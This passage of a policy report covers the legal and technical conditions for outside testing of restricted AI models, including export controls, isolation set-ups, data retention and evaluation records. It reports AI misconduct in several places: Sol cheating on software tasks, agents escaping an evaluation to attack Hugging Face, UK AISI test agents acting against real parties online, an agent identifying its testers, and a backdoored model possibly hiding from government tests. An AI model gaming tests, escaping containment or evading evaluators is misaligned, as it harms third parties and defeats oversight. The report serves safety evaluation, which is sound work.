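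A request can be harder for an outside researcher to deal with than an order, because there is no published text, no license to apply for and little to challenge in court. At least one independent evaluator, METR, did get to test Sol early. By early July, when the Center's newsletter came out, METR had found that Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting.

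Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the administration's approach as volatile. Volatility is a particular problem for research, because researchers comparing models over several months need all of them to stay available.

### When sharing a model counts as an export

Export controls can apply to a conversation inside an American laboratory, because releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A professor who gives controlled files to a visiting Indian student is treated as having exported them to India, and may face penalties if she needed a license and did not have one.

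Giving the student a model's weights is probably a release of technology, but it is much less clear that letting her type questions into the model is one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt never sees the weights, architecture or source code, and that BIS has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. BIS took a similar view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, which were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

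Commerce would probably answer that access may still give away the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The analogy is helpful but imperfect, because distillation seems to be happening on a large scale. Anthropic accused Alibaba of using almost 29 million exchanges to extract Claude's abilities. Extraction on that scale would justify limits on bulk querying, but a red-teamer who sends a few thousand prompts is not doing anything similar.

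Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued over the June 12 letter, arguing among other things that the letter exceeded Commerce's authority. Commerce has since withdrawn the requirement, so the court may never decide that question.

Red-teamers face a further risk whether or not the model is controlled. Just Security has warned that a model's answer can contain controlled technical information. If a team tests a model that anyone may use and it explains how to build a restricted military component, showing the transcript to a foreign colleague could be a deemed export. A careful team would decide who may read the results before it runs such a test.

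### Weights, published models and fundamental research

No export classification now applies specifically to model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security created one in January 2025 as part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. It covered only closed-weight models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The bureau's regulation *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it on November 19, 2026.

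The November regulation mainly concerns chips. It requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The regulation does not stop a university from giving a foreign student access to a model.

The removal only partly reassures laboratories that hold a developer's unpublished weights. BIS can still send an "is informed" letter about a particular model, as it did in June, and Mayer Brown notes that BIS could also create a public classification for models above some technical threshold.

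Open-weight models are less exposed to export controls. Section 734.7 of the export regulations excludes published technology and software, which generally means anything the public can obtain without restrictions. An American researcher can therefore share DeepSeek's weights with a foreign colleague without exporting anything, since both can download them. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might have been able to use this exclusion for Fable because so many people used it. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic had made the service available to the public but not the model behind it.

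Section 734.8 excludes technology that arises from fundamental research, meaning research that the investigators intend to publish and on which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exclusion normally covers a paper on how easily a model can be made to produce dangerous information, but not controlled material that a laboratory receives to do the research. If BIS controlled a withheld model's weights, a university could not pass them to a foreign student just because she planned to publish. A project could also lose this exclusion if its contract for vetted access lets the developer block publication.

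### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, after the company refused to allow Claude's use for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

Courts have since disagreed about the designation, which rested on two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that the action under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood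 in mid-November.

The designation has left some room for testing in practice. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos in April, and another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI was also testing it. The NSA did not comment, so it is unclear whether it had a formal exception or the Pentagon tolerated the work without one. Other defense researchers cannot safely rely on the NSA's example without knowing which.

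A ban on an American developer can be harder to work around than a ban on DeepSeek. Anthropic does not publish its weights, so a Pentagon laboratory cannot download a copy and test it on a machine that the company cannot alter, which would be the natural way to address the risk that the court described. To test the model, the laboratory needs the cooperation of the company that the Pentagon has told it to avoid.

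### China's draft export controls

China's proposed controls would treat remote access in the opposite way to the American letter. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the list would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not using it through a website, app or API. A foreign researcher could keep sending prompts to a model in China even if its developer could not install it on a server in Singapore.

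The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. CAISI could therefore keep testing its downloaded copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, as could anyone else with copies.

Access to future models is less certain. China's commerce ministry proposes simplified licensing for open-source exports, so a Chinese developer might need approval before posting a listed model's weights. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse.

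If the Chinese government withheld the weights of a strong model, foreign evaluators could test it only through the API. They would have to send their test questions to servers in China, and could not easily check that the model stayed the same between tests. American agencies covered by the DeepSeek bans would also need an exception to use DeepSeek's API.

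## How restricted models are isolated for testing

Evaluators who run a downloaded model on their own machines can keep their test questions from its developer. However, the model can still attack other people's websites if those machines are connected to the internet.

Depending on the model and the test, isolation may have to do any of three jobs:

- keep the tester's data from the model's developer
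- keep withheld weights from thieves
- keep a model that acts as an agent, using tools and taking steps on its own, from reaching outside systems

Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so a laboratory testing them doesn't need to keep them secret, but it may have a lot of sensitive data to protect. By contrast, Anthropic has to guard the weights of Mythos 5, and it receives every prompt that an approved tester sends. With either model, the tester has to contain the agent's actions, because an agent's tools usually run on the tester's side. Mythos runs on a server that Anthropic controls, but its commands go out from the tester's network.

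An isolation measure that works well against one threat can be useless against another. If a withheld model's weights fill 1.6 terabytes, a thief could copy them in under four hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. Capping outbound traffic at 10 megabits per second would lengthen the theft to about 15 days, which would give security staff a good chance of noticing it. The cap would do almost nothing to protect a confidential test question, which is a few kilobytes long, or to stop an agent from sending the short commands needed for a cyberattack.

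| Measure | Tester's data | Withheld weights | Outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running downloaded weights on the tester's own server | Kept from the developer, unless software on the server sends it out | Not relevant if the weights are public | No protection |
| Using the developer's API | No protection | Tester never holds a copy, though a stolen key lets a thief use the model | No protection |
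| Capping the speed of outbound traffic | Very little protection | Slows theft a great deal | Very little protection |
| Disconnecting the server from the internet | Strong protection | Strong against remote theft, weak against an insider with a disk | Strong protection |
| Giving the agent invented data and a simulated network | Leaves only the test itself to leak | No protection | Strong, if the simulation has no route out |

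### CAISI's set-up for GLM-5.2

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 describes how it hosted the model in enough detail for another laboratory to copy most of the setup. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and used a compressed version, called FP8, which stores each weight in eight bits instead of the original 16 and needs half the memory. Compression can change a model's answers, but CAISI chose FP8 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users.

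CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers, using Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips. It used Z.ai's recommended settings, including those for how much text the model can handle and how random its answers are, and set the model's reasoning to the maximum length allowed.

CAISI then checked the installation by rerunning two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, one of graduate-level science questions and one from a high-school mathematics contest. The scores matched, which suggested that CAISI had configured the model correctly and that the compression had done little damage. On its own mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that tells the model how to lay out its answer. Scores were 5–10% lower without it, so a tester who didn't know about the prompt would have underestimated the model.

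Both tests consist of questions with short answers, so a match is weak evidence that the model refuses dangerous requests as its developer intended, or that it handles tools properly over a task lasting hundreds of steps.

CAISI kept its private test questions from the Chinese developers by not using their APIs. The developers could otherwise have trained on the questions and made their next model look better than it was. In the same study, CAISI used cloud APIs for the OpenAI and Anthropic models because it had no weights to download, so the privacy of those questions depends on what the companies and their cloud providers do with them. An American tester would want a written promise, like the one in Europe's code of practice, that the companies will not train on its prompts without permission.

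Self-hosting protects the tester's data only if nothing on the server sends it out. Model weights are only numbers, but a download can also include program code, which the software that runs the model may execute. One published set-up for Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, turns on an option that allows such code to run. Malicious code could contact an outside server before the model answers any questions. A careful tester would therefore review or replace the code and also block outbound connections. CAISI did not publish details of its network controls.

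CAISI also ran some tests in simulated environments, where the model couldn't damage anything real. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, to make it carry out a malicious task. CAISI's benchmark for this attack uses a simulated office with invented people, emails, calendars and documents.

### Why the API might give different results

CAISI's caution about API results makes sense because a company that hosts a model can filter its inputs and outputs, add hidden instructions or use a more compressed version. It can also change any of these overnight. Filters affect safeguards most directly. If the downloaded GLM-5.2 answers a hacking request, a filter on Z.ai's service might block the same request or remove the answer.

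The version to test depends on whose behavior is the concern. CAISI's set-up is right for measuring what a criminal could do with the downloaded weights. It is less suitable for judging the risk to an employee who uses Z.ai's own service, because that service includes any filters and hidden instructions Z.ai has added.

A laboratory not covered by the bans could test both the downloaded weights and the API. It could run its private questions on the weights and send only public questions to the API, from an account that holds no sensitive information. The developer would learn that someone was running a benchmark, and might well guess who, but would not see the private questions.

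### Testing Kimi K3 before the weights came out

Testers who insist on using downloaded weights have to wait for their release. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Between those dates, the British and American institutes reported on the model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only a "selective set of cyber evaluations", which they attributed to the specifics of the model's "hosting setup".

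The institutes did not explain what the problem was. Until the weights came out, somebody else presumably controlled the servers, so the institutes may have been reluctant to expose their private tests. That can't be the whole reason, because they did use some private benchmarks. The service may also have been too slow or too limited for a full set of tests. Each of their ten attempts at a simulated attack on a corporate network could use up to 100 million tokens.

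The restriction made K3's results less certain. UK AISI and CAISI based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores drew on more tasks from more areas of hacking, so K3's score had a wider margin of error. The joint assessment covered only hacking, whereas CAISI's study of GLM-5.2 had also covered biology safeguards and agent hijacking. UK AISI planned to give K3 the same hacking tests as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro once the weights were available.

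Moonshot has since posted the full weights on Hugging Face, according to *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026). The planned gap of 11 days is short compared with the time a thorough evaluation takes. For example, NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, a month after Z.ai published that model. But officials and journalists want to know about a new model in its first week, and a partial test with a clear warning is more useful to them than no results. If a developer never publishes the weights, the partial test may be the only evaluation available to anyone outside the company.

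### The hardware needed for 2.8 trillion parameters

Once the weights are public, a tester still needs a computer large enough to run them. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a tester would need 20 of them just to hold the model, with almost no memory left to run it.

The version that Moonshot released is smaller. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists the format as MXFP4, which stores each weight in four bits, or half a byte. The weights then total about 1.4 terabytes, which needs ten H200s. MXFP4 also stores a scaling factor for each block of 32 weights, which adds about 6%, so 11 chips is more realistic. The download in a similar four-bit format from Nvidia is about 1.6 terabytes, which needs 12.

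A tester can't save memory by loading only part of the model. K3 contains 896 specialized sub-networks, known as experts, and activates 16 of them for each token, so it uses only 104 billion parameters at a time. The selection changes from one token to the next, so the server has to keep all the experts loaded.

The model also needs working memory for the text it is handling. Servers typically hold eight chips, so a laboratory would need either two H200 servers or one server with the newer B300s, eight of which have a little over two terabytes of memory in total. One published configuration for eight B300s limits K3 to 196,608 tokens at a time, less than a fifth of the roughly one million it can handle. An agent working through a long hacking task may reach that limit and lose track of what it has done. A laboratory that economizes on hardware could therefore underestimate the model's abilities.

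Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, so renting is more practical for a short study. If a cloud company charged $5 an hour for each chip, eight B300s would cost $40 an hour, about $6,700 for a week or $350,000 for a year. A government institute or a large security firm could afford to keep K3 available all year, and a university group with a decent grant could afford a few weeks. A doctoral student paying for it herself probably could not afford to run it.

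Her cheapest option would be an American company that hosts K3 and charges by the token. The host would see her questions but Moonshot would not, and she would have to trust that the host had configured the model properly. CAISI avoided such companies, but they are a reasonable compromise for an academic whose questions are not sensitive. She should name the host and the test date in her paper, and rerun a few published tests to check that the model behaves as expected.

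Self-hosting also leaves the tester responsible for details that a provider would normally handle. Moonshot AI trained K3 to work with its earlier reasoning included at every turn of a long conversation. Testing software that discards this reasoning to save space could make the model perform worse as an agent without affecting its score on single questions. A laboratory could miss the problem if it checked its installation only with single questions, like those in CAISI's two reproduced tests.

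K3's custom license is less of an obstacle. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that it requires some companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above certain user or revenue thresholds to carry branding. These conditions don't apply to internal use, which means use that doesn't give third parties access to the software, its outputs or its abilities. Publishing test transcripts might not count as internal use, since transcripts are outputs, but a research group is unlikely to sell access or reach the thresholds.

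### Agents that act outside the test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face's networks, as described in Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The *Incident Report* (2026) from UK AISI describes a different failure there in the same month. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent went outside its task and acted against real people or organizations on the live internet. Mythos 5 took most of these actions. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

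UK AISI built the sandbox to separate agents from its other systems. No agent escaped or tried to attack those systems. But everyone outside the institute was exposed, because UK AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on to give the models the same resources as a human attacker, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters.

The agents' activity began on July 25, and the institute's security staff noticed it on July 28. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the evaluation as it ran. The institute had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and acknowledged that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

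It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It also introduced real-time monitoring and redesigned its evaluations, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Better task design matters because some of the agents had received faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible by the intended route. The faulty instructions do not fully explain the misbehavior, since other agents misbehaved with correct ones.

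UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests during the repairs and could not resume most of its evaluation work until around October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For about two months, the incident limited what one of the world's best-equipped testers could learn about new models.

Cutting off the internet would be safer but would make some tests less informative. An agent may fail a task only because it cannot download an ordinary tool, and officials could wrongly conclude that the model was harmless. A laboratory can reduce this problem by copying the tools it expects an agent to need onto a server inside the sandbox. But the laboratory can't anticipate every tool, and the test should also measure an attacker's resourcefulness in finding new ones.

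Agents can also uncover information about the tester. In April 2026, UK AISI described placing an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the organization running it, inferred one operator's identity and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. If such an agent also had internet access, it could expose the tester's data even if the model ran on the tester's own server. A model with a backdoor might use the same clues to avoid triggering it during government tests.

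Testers can check a sandbox before they rely on it. In March the institute released SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of containers, a common way of separating programs on a shared machine. In July the institute described using frontier models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes. A laboratory could run a new model on the benchmark first, and give it more dangerous tasks only if it failed to escape.

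### What the rules ask for

American exceptions for banned models include few written requirements for isolation. Section 1532 leaves precautions to the Secretary of Defense, the intelligence agencies' standards under section 6604 do not appear to be public, and Texas A&M leaves each project to work out its own control plan. CAISI's account of its GLM-5.2 tests is more specific, but it does not bind other laboratories.

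Developers set more concrete conditions. Most of Anthropic's requirements for its Red Team tier, such as background checks, keep unauthorized people from using a withheld model. Its limits on outbound traffic can also help contain an agent. None of these conditions prevents Anthropic from seeing the tester's prompts, and Anthropic has little reason to require such privacy.

Some guidance covers outside testing more broadly. RUSI (2026), a British defense and security think tank, consulted 39 experts, including staff from frontier AI companies, and produced a matrix of the risks each type of access creates and ways to reduce them. UK AISI recommends in its sandboxing guidelines that testers adapt the sandbox to the evaluation. The Australian government's cyber security website has a publication called *Securing AI testing environments*.

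A Pentagon laboratory seeking a waiver for DeepSeek's weights could propose precautions without waiting for a standard. It could download the files on an ordinary computer outside the Pentagon's network, compare them with a copy from a second site, and read any code that came with them. It could then move them by disk to a server with no outside connection, use only invented data, and wipe the server at the end. Comparing the two copies would reveal tampering by one of the sites, but not a backdoor built in by DeepSeek. The laboratory would not need elaborate protection against theft of the weights, since anyone can download them for free.

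These precautions would not suit a laboratory testing Mythos through an API, which needs a connection. The laboratory would have to block every connection except the one to Anthropic, and would ideally put the agent's tools on a separate machine with no connection. If an official copied the conditions from one kind of exception to the other, the rules would either prevent the test or fail to address the main risk. A better standard would state which of the three jobs applies and let the laboratory show how it will do it.

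### Containment in the FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering whether to require containment by law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026), the bill would set requirements based on a developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's last action as referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

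Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who helped introduce the bill, wants to add "explicit containment prescription guidelines" to it in response to the OpenAI incident. He told an audience at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the bill already assumes companies will work on containment and encourages third parties to help ensure it, Defense One reported. He offered no wording and asked for advice on how to write containment practices into law without relying on developers to volunteer.

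The bill targets frontier developers, so new containment language might not apply directly to a university running DeepSeek's weights. It could still affect outside testers if developers included the requirements in their access agreements. The effect on testing would depend largely on how specific the language was. A rule requiring every test to run offline would have prevented the incident at UK AISI, but it would also rule out API access, which is how most outsiders reach withheld models. A rule requiring developers to list the systems an agent could reach, and to have someone able to stop it in real time, would leave more room for useful tests.

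A competing proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a response to a dangerous AI incident. The draft generally excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*. This exclusion would spare testers from a shutdown order after a failed experiment, but it might also prevent the department from using this power against an agent that escaped from a test and attacked somebody else's network.

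## What researchers must record, report and keep confidential

A laboratory that wipes its server after testing DeepSeek erases the evidence of what it did, unless it has saved the logs elsewhere. Neither section 1532 nor section 6604 requires such logs, though the officials who set the precautions could add that condition. Congress has focused mainly on paperwork before a test. Developers of withheld models also want paperwork, but they keep a copy of the test as well, and their contracts can limit what researchers disclose afterwards.

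### Notices and justifications before a test

The No Adversarial AI Act, still before the U.S. Congress, would require an agency that grants an exception to send written notice to the White House budget office and one committee in each chamber. The bill does not specify what the notice must contain, so a paragraph naming the model and the legal ground would presumably be enough. The agency would not have to report later whether the test took place or what the results were. Still, an official who approved a weak request could expect questions from outside the agency.

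The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, also before the U.S. Congress, would require a documented plan for reducing risk but does not name anyone to receive it. If data leaked, an investigator could compare the plan with what the laboratory did. A laboratory could also reuse a good plan for its next model.

Under the House bill, Congress would learn that an exception exists but not how the agency will contain the model. The Senate bill requires a containment plan, but possibly nobody outside the agency would know about it. Requiring a short notice with the plan attached would fix both problems with little extra work, since the agency has to think through the precautions anyway.

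Developers also ask applicants to justify their need for access. According to OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, members of its program for vetted cybersecurity users must provide extra identification and describe their professional use. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* limits access to approved internal use and forbids extending it to external users, so a journal's reviewer could not repeat an experiment through the author's account.

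### Anthropic's 30-day retention rule

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept customers' prompts to its Mythos-class models, and the models' answers, for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The class includes the public Fable models as well as Mythos. The rule applies on every platform that offers the models, including the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes 30 days as a minimum, because the company keeps data longer for safety investigations or when the law requires it.

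The rule mainly affects organizations that had zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. To use a covered model, an administrator normally has to turn on retention for a workspace and accept extra terms. Until then, requests to the model return an error, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*. A laboratory can put its Mythos experiments in a separate workspace and keep its other work under zero retention.

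Anthropic's reason for retaining traffic is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Each version may look unremarkable on its own. Retained traffic would also help the company work out what unauthorized users had done. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Latta mentions reports that such users reached Mythos through an outside vendor's systems.

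By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the retained data. If an automated system flags something as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it. A log records each time they do, and they cannot alter it. Anthropic also promised at launch not to train new models on the data, according to the announcement quoted in lebovic's forum thread, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*.

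These protections are weakest for red-teamers. Testing how well the safeguards resist best-of-N jailbreaking requires sending the same traffic as an attacker, which will probably trigger the flags. Reviewers may read flagged data, and it is exempt from the automatic deletion that normally happens after 30 days.

### Confidential test sets

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI models on abstract puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 in June because of the retention rule. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the foundation offered to post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Under *ARC Prize Verified*, the foundation requires zero data retention from every provider whose models it tests. The danger is again that a developer could train on the questions.

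Anthropic's promise not to train on the data reduces this risk, but an outside evaluator cannot check that the company keeps it, and the questions would still be on someone else's servers for a month. The Foundation admits that zero retention is also imperfect, since questions may leak gradually through any outside API. It therefore releases a new version of its benchmark about once a year and watches for changes in the gap between a model's scores on the public and confidential puzzles.

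The Foundation eventually published some scores. ARC Prize Foundation's *Results* lists scores for Fable 5 and 5.1 on the first two versions of the benchmark but not on the third and newest, and for Fable 5.2 on all three. It does not explain how the Foundation settled the retention problem. The missing scores may have a cause other than that problem, because several models from other developers also lack a score on the third version.

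Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement around the start of September, after businesses objected and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. According to its current list of covered models, Anthropic offers zero retention only to eligible customers, only for the Fable models and only for a limited time. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, therefore overstates the change. Eligible customers are supposed to move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a new system that lets them store the monitoring data in their own cloud.

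The temporary option covers customers' "own internal business applications", which may not include running a public benchmark. A vetted researcher testing Mythos should assume that Anthropic will keep the prompts unless it has agreed otherwise in writing.

OpenAI does not include zero retention in Trusted Access either, so customers have to arrange it separately. In August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect misuse without retaining prompts (Willing, 2026, *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*).

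*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a more thorough solution, which Google tested on a Gemini Flash Lite model with partners including Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The model answers the test questions inside a sealed computing environment, so Google cannot see the questions and the evaluator cannot see the weights. Cryptographic checks let both sides confirm this. The method would have met the ARC Prize Foundation's objection. But a developer that cannot see the prompts also cannot search them for misuse, so it would have to trust the evaluator. Such trust seems reasonable for a government institute but harder to justify for an applicant the company barely knows.

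### Project Glasswing's confidentiality terms

Researchers may also have to keep their own findings confidential. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it expected partners to share information with each other "to the extent they're able" and promised a public report within 90 days (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Partners also signed confidentiality terms that required them to keep their findings inside the program, according to Quartz (2026).

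Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued that a hospital or utility with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller organizations that run similar software, many of which would never get the model themselves. His letter, reproduced in the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), asked Anthropic to cancel the part of its non-disclosure agreement that restricted such warnings, and urged OpenAI to let members of its own cyber program share serious findings.

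Anthropic replied that there had never been "a specific Glasswing NDA", but partners had signed a promise of confidentiality. A spokesperson said the partners had asked for the confidentiality terms (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). They wanted assurances before they shared sensitive findings, and they feared that attackers would target them if their involvement became known. The agreements are not public, so it is hard to tell how strict the terms were. Anthropic later said that members had worked with third parties to assess the model's findings within the first weeks.

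There was also a good reason to hold back technical details. By May 22, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down its reporting. Publishing the 455 unpatched flaws would have given attackers a list of targets. The industry usually waits 90 days after finding a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, before disclosing it.

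In mid-May Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally reveal their participation and share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. They may now share these with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media or the public, subject to responsible-disclosure norms. Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to his letter. But Anthropic had started informing partners the week before the letter, which Quartz dates to May 18, so the letter can't have been the original cause. Other critics may have pressed the company earlier.

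The new terms seem clearly better. Partners that fear attackers should be allowed to stay quiet, but their fear does not justify silencing partners that want to warn others. Responsible disclosure already addresses the danger of publishing too soon. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* pointed out that the change did not give anyone else access to the model. Outsiders therefore still depend on what partners choose to tell them. A partner that noticed Mythos behaving badly could presumably publish that too, since the permission covers "findings", but the public discussion was almost entirely about flaws in other people's software.

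Researchers who have to wait to publish can still show what they knew and when. For unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. An evaluator could do the same with a confidential test set or an unwelcome result whose publication a contract delays.

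### What a useful evaluation record contains

An evaluation record should let another laboratory repeat the test, or at least see why its own results differ. The appendix to CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is a good example.

| Item | What CAISI recorded | Why another tester needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | GLM-5.2, compressed to the FP8 format | A different compression can change the answers |
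| Hosting | Downloaded weights on CAISI's own cloud servers | A company's API may add filters or hidden instructions |
| Safeguards | System-level safeguards off for the American models' capability tests and on for their safeguard tests; trained refusals always active | A refusal can look like a lack of ability |
| Settings | Z.ai's recommended settings, with maximum reasoning | Less reasoning usually means lower scores |
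| Agent software | The standard agent in Inspect, adjusted for ExploitBench | The software determines which tools a model has and what it remembers |
| Limits | 500,000 or 1 million weighted tokens per task; 300 messages on ExploitBench | A model may fail only because it ran out of budget |

CAISI's token limit applies to a weighted total, which counts output tokens in full, unique input tokens at 23% and total input tokens at 2%. Total input includes repeated text because an agent normally resends its whole conversation at each step. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 tokens of new material, and its total input comes to 15 million. Its weighted total is 200,000 + 92,000 + 300,000, or 592,000. That would exceed the 500,000 CAISI allowed on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but not the 1 million it allowed on its hardest hacking puzzles. To reproduce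 either limit, a tester would need to know the weights as well as the number of tokens allowed.

The test setup can change a model's score considerably. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets, according to CAISI. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two API settings, one that kept the model's earlier reasoning and one that condensed long conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, accepted that providers may use different general-purpose settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

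Safeguards can affect scores even more. At launch, Fable 5 either refused a flagged question or passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, depending on how the tester had connected to it. The testing company Vals AI scored it both ways on a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.18% when Opus answered the flagged questions, ranking second on Vals AI's list, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, ranking 94th. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch to Opus in a separate log entry, not in the answer. An evaluator who saved only the answers therefore could not tell which model had written them.

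CAISI's record has some gaps. It refers to Z.ai's recommended settings without giving most of the values, which Z.ai could later change. It does not give the dates on which CAISI queried the American models through their APIs, although a provider can adjust a model's filters at any time. It also does not identify the exact revision of the GLM-5.2 files. Outsiders can't repeat the tests that use CAISI's private questions, however good the record is. CAISI does say which numbers it measured, though, and marks DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% on the hacking puzzles as an estimate from a subset of them.

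For the first two versions of its benchmark, the ARC Prize Foundation publishes the models' outputs on public puzzles, along with the cost, time taken and score for each puzzle. A laboratory testing a restricted model could publish the same records for harmless tasks and keep transcripts private when they contain working exploits.

### Who reads the records and who counts the exceptions

Even members of Congress can have trouble getting records from a developer. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and other members wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had hacked unsuspecting companies. They complained that Anthropic had not released the relevant logs, according to *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026), published by Casar's office. Anthropic replied on August 24. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office objected that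 the company still had not explained its rules for when staff must report an incident to the government and the people affected.

No government or developer appears to publish how many exceptions it has granted. The House bill would make the list of foreign AI public, but not the exceptions to it. Texas agencies report their exceptions to DIR, but any public tally is hard to find. Anthropic publishes detailed counts of the bugs Mythos has found, but not of the researchers it has turned away or the customers it has exempted from data retention.

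Without these numbers, outsiders can't tell whether a waiver process works. Suppose the Pentagon had granted three waivers for DeepSeek. The process would look generous if laboratories had made three requests, but effectively a ban if they had made 300. Even the number of requests would be misleading if most laboratories had given up before applying. Outsiders also can't judge how long decisions take, whether universities fare worse than large companies, or how often approved projects have leaked data. Figures on leaks would be especially useful to officials deciding whether to risk granting a waiver.

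Agencies have some reason for secrecy, because revealing that a particular intelligence agency had asked to study a particular model could show an adversary what the agency was worried about. Publishing annual totals of requests, approvals, refusals and security incidents, along with the median waiting time, would reveal much less. Anthropic's dashboard of software flaws shows that an organization can publish totals while withholding the dangerous details.

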